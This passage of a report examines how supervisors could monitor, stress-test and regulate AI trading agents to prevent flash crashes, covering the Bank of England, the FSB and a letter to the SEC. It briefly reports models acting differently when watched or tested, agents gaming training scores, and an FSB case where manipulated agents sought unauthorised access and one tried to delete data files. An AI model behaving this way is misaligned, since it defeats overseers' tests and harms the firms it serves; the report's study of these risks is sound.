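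Monitoring can do most good before a crash, while there is still time to lower a limit or warn a vendor. Supervisors could compare the number of a company's shares that AI agents hold with the number normally traded in a day. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 200 agents with 60,000 shares were enough to make a crash likely. If 50 million of a large company's shares are traded each day, 60,000 shares are about 0.1% of daily volume. For a small company with a daily volume of 200,000 shares, they are 30%. Supervisors could concentrate on thinly traded shares like the small company's, but they would need brokers to report what agents hold.

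Marked orders would also let a supervisor measure how alike the agents are. If each of N agents sells in a fraction p of minutes, and the average correlation between their decisions is ρ, the number of sellers per minute has

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In the earlier example of 1,000 agents that each sell in 5% of minutes, independent decisions gave a standard deviation of about 7 sellers. If the standard deviation in the records were 98 instead, ρ would have to be about 0.2. The supervisor could calculate this from the records without seeing the agents' prompts.

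A low ρ on quiet days would not be very reassuring, since agents that usually trade differently might all sell on the same alarming headline. Data from the minutes after important announcements would be more informative, although there is less of it. Supervisors also cannot tell from ρ whether agents sold together because they share a model or because the news was bad for everyone.

### During and after a crash

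During a flash crash, supervisors can do very little they have not prepared in advance, because the standard trade reports arrive the next day. Exchanges watch orders as they come in and can halt trading, but each sees only its own market. Supervisors can do more once trading has stopped. They can ask whether a linked market should stop too, press a company or government office to deny a false report, and find out whether a vendor has discovered a fault.

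After a crash, investigators can use the records to reconstruct who sold, in what order and at what price. In 2010 this took almost five months. The audit trail should make gathering the data faster, but drawing conclusions from it will probably remain slow. Regulators took two years to fine Citigroup for its error, even though they already knew which firm and which order to examine.

Investigators will want to know why an AI trader sold, which adds a difficulty. For a language-model agent, they would need the exact model version, the prompt and the news it had read, but the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Even with all of these, rerunning the model may produce a different order. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases after the false headline in Wang and Saxena's test, so an investigator who reran such a decision only once could conclude that the model would have held. Many reruns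 would provide an estimate of the probability of selling, which is useful for improving safeguards but is weaker evidence about a single trade.

### The Bank of England's changing position

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the Bank of England's assessment of the current danger hardly changed, but its view of what to do about it did:

| Date | Current danger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No systemic risk from AI in financial markets | Monitor, and raise any concerns with firms |
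| April 2026 | Firms do not yet use advanced AI in ways that pose systemic risk | Run simulations and scenario analysis |
| June 2026 | Trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks | Consider new guardrails and accountability rules |
| November 2026 | Limited use of agents in systemically important functions | Strengthen safeguards as agents gain authority |

The Bank of England's monitoring started from its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which covered AI in markets, AI in banks' and insurers' decisions, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. In October, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank's job was to watch whether AI use was growing as expected and to ask, "Is there a new risk we haven't thought about?" Commons reported that possible risks included herding and closer links between important markets, such as the market for British government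 bonds. If the Bank found a problem, it would usually speak to the firms first and then to regulators.

The Treasury Committee described this as a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, disagreed in a letter that the committee published in April 2026. She pointed to the Bank's scenario analysis and its work with other countries on AI agents in trading. According to Bruce, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said earlier that month that the risks could rise rapidly. Both sides had a point. The Bank was studying the problem, but the research that Breeden described would not restrain any trader until somebody acted on its results.

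In June, Breeden went further and said that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers, reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that those frameworks were sufficient.

Breeden doubted that people could approve everything agents do, because agents carry out whole sequences of actions by themselves and the financial system is likely to run more autonomously, on a larger scale and at greater speed. Breeden gave no calculation, but a rough one shows that the argument is stronger for brokers than for customers who approve only their own orders. A customer whose agent places ten orders a day could approve them all in under a minute, at five seconds each. A broker checking orders at the same speed for 150,000 such customers would need about 260 employees working eight hours a day. If the agent also needed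 approval for every search, calculation and cancelled order, the customer would soon give up too. Breeden's objection applies to approving every action, so people could still approve a few important ones.

AI is also improving so quickly that a survey of its use in finance could be badly out of date before the next one appears. Breeden cited research in which the length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. At the 2024 rate, that length would grow 64-fold in two years, which is about the gap between the Bank's last two surveys of AI in finance.

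Besides a market-wide stop for faulty AI, the Bank is considering whether developers could build public policy goals into an agent's objectives. For example, an agent might receive a lower score in training for selling heavily into a thin market. This is appealing because it would work before a halt was necessary. But the agent's owner would bear the cost of selling more slowly, while everyone in the market would share the benefit, so few owners would adopt it voluntarily. An agent could also learn to score well without behaving as its designers intended.

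The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and act differently when someone is watching, and said that a human must be answerable for the models. A firm can meet that demand for accountability without anyone approving individual trades. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

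The Bank's November 2026 Financial Stability Report focused on the borrowing behind the AI boom, judging by Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), but it also covered agents. Business Quarter reports the committee's view that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent did what its owner intended. Firms will also need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had authority to do. Today's order records lack most of this information. If firms recorded it in a common format, supervisors could use the same data to look for agents that sell together.

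### Stress exercises and simulated markets

In a stress exercise, a supervisor describes a shock, firms report what they would do, and the supervisor works out how their combined actions would change the market. The firms then respond to the new conditions. The Bank of England ran such an exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario, in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. It showed that some funds expected to borrow more from banks than the banks were willing to lend, which no firm could have discovered by testing itself.

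An exercise for AI agents could work the same way. Suppose a share's price falls 2%, and five brokers each report that their customers' agents would then sell 20,000 shares. If every 100,000 shares sold lower the price by 1%, their combined sales of 100,000 shares would lower it by another 1%.

| | One broker's own estimate | All five together |
|---|---|---|
| First fall | 2% | 2% |
| Shares sold in response | 20,000 | 100,000 |
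| Further fall in the first round | 0.2% | 1% |
| Feedback strength g | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total fall after all rounds | 2.2% | 4% |

Each broker, looking only at its own customers, would reasonably conclude that its agents hardly matter.

The estimated fall depends heavily on the assumed price impact. If buyers withdrew and each sale moved the price 50% further, the total fall would be 8% instead of 4%. A supervisor who used price impact from calm days would therefore probably underestimate the fall when buyers withdraw. The exercise needs to include market makers who are honest about when they would leave the market.

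Exercises with people are also slow, because participants may take days or weeks to decide how they would respond. That pace is reasonable for a crisis in the bond market, but a supervisor learns little from it about the first three minutes of a flash crash. Software can respond at its real speed, so a supervisor could put the actual trading agents into a simulated market instead of asking their owners to predict what they would do. The Bank is experimenting with simulated markets in Project Logos. Breeden has also raised the possibility of a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the financial system in which participants interact.

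Such a simulation would start with the agents, their holdings and loss limits, a rule for how orders move prices, and a shock such as a false headline. It would produce a range of price paths and a record of which agents sold in each. The supervisor could change one input at a time to see whether a lower loss limit or more varied timing of trades made the price fall smaller.

Rare crashes are easy to miss. If a crash happens in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. It takes about 300 runs to bring that below 5%. That many runs take little compute with simple programs but can take a lot when hundreds of language-model agents each make many decisions per run.

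The agents may also behave differently in a simulation than in a real market. Breeden cited evidence that some models do so when tested. A model may recognise that it is being tested, or recognise the event on which the supervisor based the test, as Gemini did when the fake tweet named Barack Obama. A supervisor could avoid the second problem by inventing the event, and reduce the first by comparing the agent's simulated decisions with its live orders on ordinary days, though its behaviour in a real crash would remain uncertain. Test results also apply only to the version tested, so a vendor's next update could make them obsolete.

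### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot bind them. On 10 June 2026 it published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for consultation. According to Orrick (2026), a law firm, the FSB did not intend the practices as an international standard or develop them for the risks of frontier AI models, although some would help with those risks.

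The final version followed on 15 October, with additions on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists 12 voluntary practices, four on how a firm governs AI in general and eight on how it chooses, tests and runs particular systems. The practice on human oversight is to supervise each system in proportion to its risks, complexity and autonomy. This fits the view that people should concentrate on important decisions, but each firm has to judge what is proportionate.

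In one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer tested AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. A trading firm could run similar tests to see whether a hostile message can make an agent sell.

The practices are mostly about managing AI within a single institution. The advice on outside suppliers, which includes concentration in the supply chain, comes closest to addressing the problem of similar agents. A firm that follows it may find out that it depends too much on one AI company, but not how many other firms' agents use the same model and own the same shares.

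### The letter to the SEC

In the United States, three retail brokers introduced AI services in quick succession. Public began to introduce its AI agents on 31 March 2026, Robinhood followed on 27 May, and SoFi launched a product called Composer in late June, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*. On 23 June, a group of Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, that these services raised serious questions about investor protection, brokers' responsibilities and the integrity of the market (Foster and Sherman, 2026).

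Democratic lawmakers asked the SEC what oversight and guidance existed for agentic AI trading, and whether it had evaluated the risks. They also asked about the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and "AI agents themselves", according to the Office of Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026). An agent has no money to pay a fine, so in practice a person or company would have to bear its responsibility. The lawmakers also asked whether existing securities laws were sufficient or Congress needed to act, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026).

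The SEC was asked for answers by 31 July. Two weeks after that date, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply. The SEC may have answered privately, and brokers still have duties because the market access rule already applies to agents' orders. But brokers and customers lack a public explanation of who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions.

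### The dispute over new rules

The best argument for relying on existing rules is that they govern what a trader does, whatever technology the trader uses. A cap on order size stops an oversized order from a person, a fixed-rule program or a neural network. Knight and Citigroup both failed to apply controls that were already available, and a special rule for AI would not have helped either firm. Such a rule would also need a definition of AI, which is hard to write when a trained model forecasts the price and a conventional program places the order. Firms might redesign systems to fall outside the definition, and the technology might change before the rule took effect. Nobody has documented a large flash crash caused by AI agents, so regulators would have to guess which requirements would prevent one.

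Supporters of new rules can still argue that existing duties leave a gap, because they apply to each firm separately, while agents at different firms can cause a crash together. Suppose 40 brokers each have ten agents, and every agent sells 300 shares. Each broker sends orders for only 3,000 shares, and these orders are small, correctly priced and fully covered by the customers' holdings. Together, the brokers sell 120,000 shares. Every broker could pass an inspection on the day of the crash, and none would have the data or much incentive to prevent it. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern in November 2026 about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

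Waiting for evidence is also risky if real markets have a threshold like the one in Wang and Saxena's simulation, because the first clear evidence might be a crash.

New rules could require reporting, testing or diversity. Under a reporting rule, brokers might mark agents' orders with the model and its version and regularly report how many shares the agents hold. Brokers would miss some agents, because customers can let them log in as if they were people. Agents with the same model may also behave differently if their prompts differ. Still, partial data would be better than the present records. Brokers that connect agents through a dedicated channel already know which accounts the agents use.

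Testing could be fairly cheap, since Wang and Saxena's main test required 324 answers from each model. A vendor could run something similar before each update. A pass would show that an agent does not sell everything on an unconfirmed headline, but supervisors would also have to run the agents in a simulated market to see how thousands of copies behave together.

A diversity requirement, such as a cap on the share of agents that use one model, has the weakest support. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and mixing three models barely changed the crash rate in the simulation with 200 agents. Varying when agents made decisions worked far better. Regulators who want more variety might therefore achieve more by requiring vendors to spread out their agents' schedules than by capping any model's share. A cap could also push customers towards worse models, and regulators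 would first have to collect data on which models customers use before they could enforce it.

Reporting therefore seems the most sensible first step. It is useful even if opponents of further rules are right, because the data could show that agents seldom sell together.
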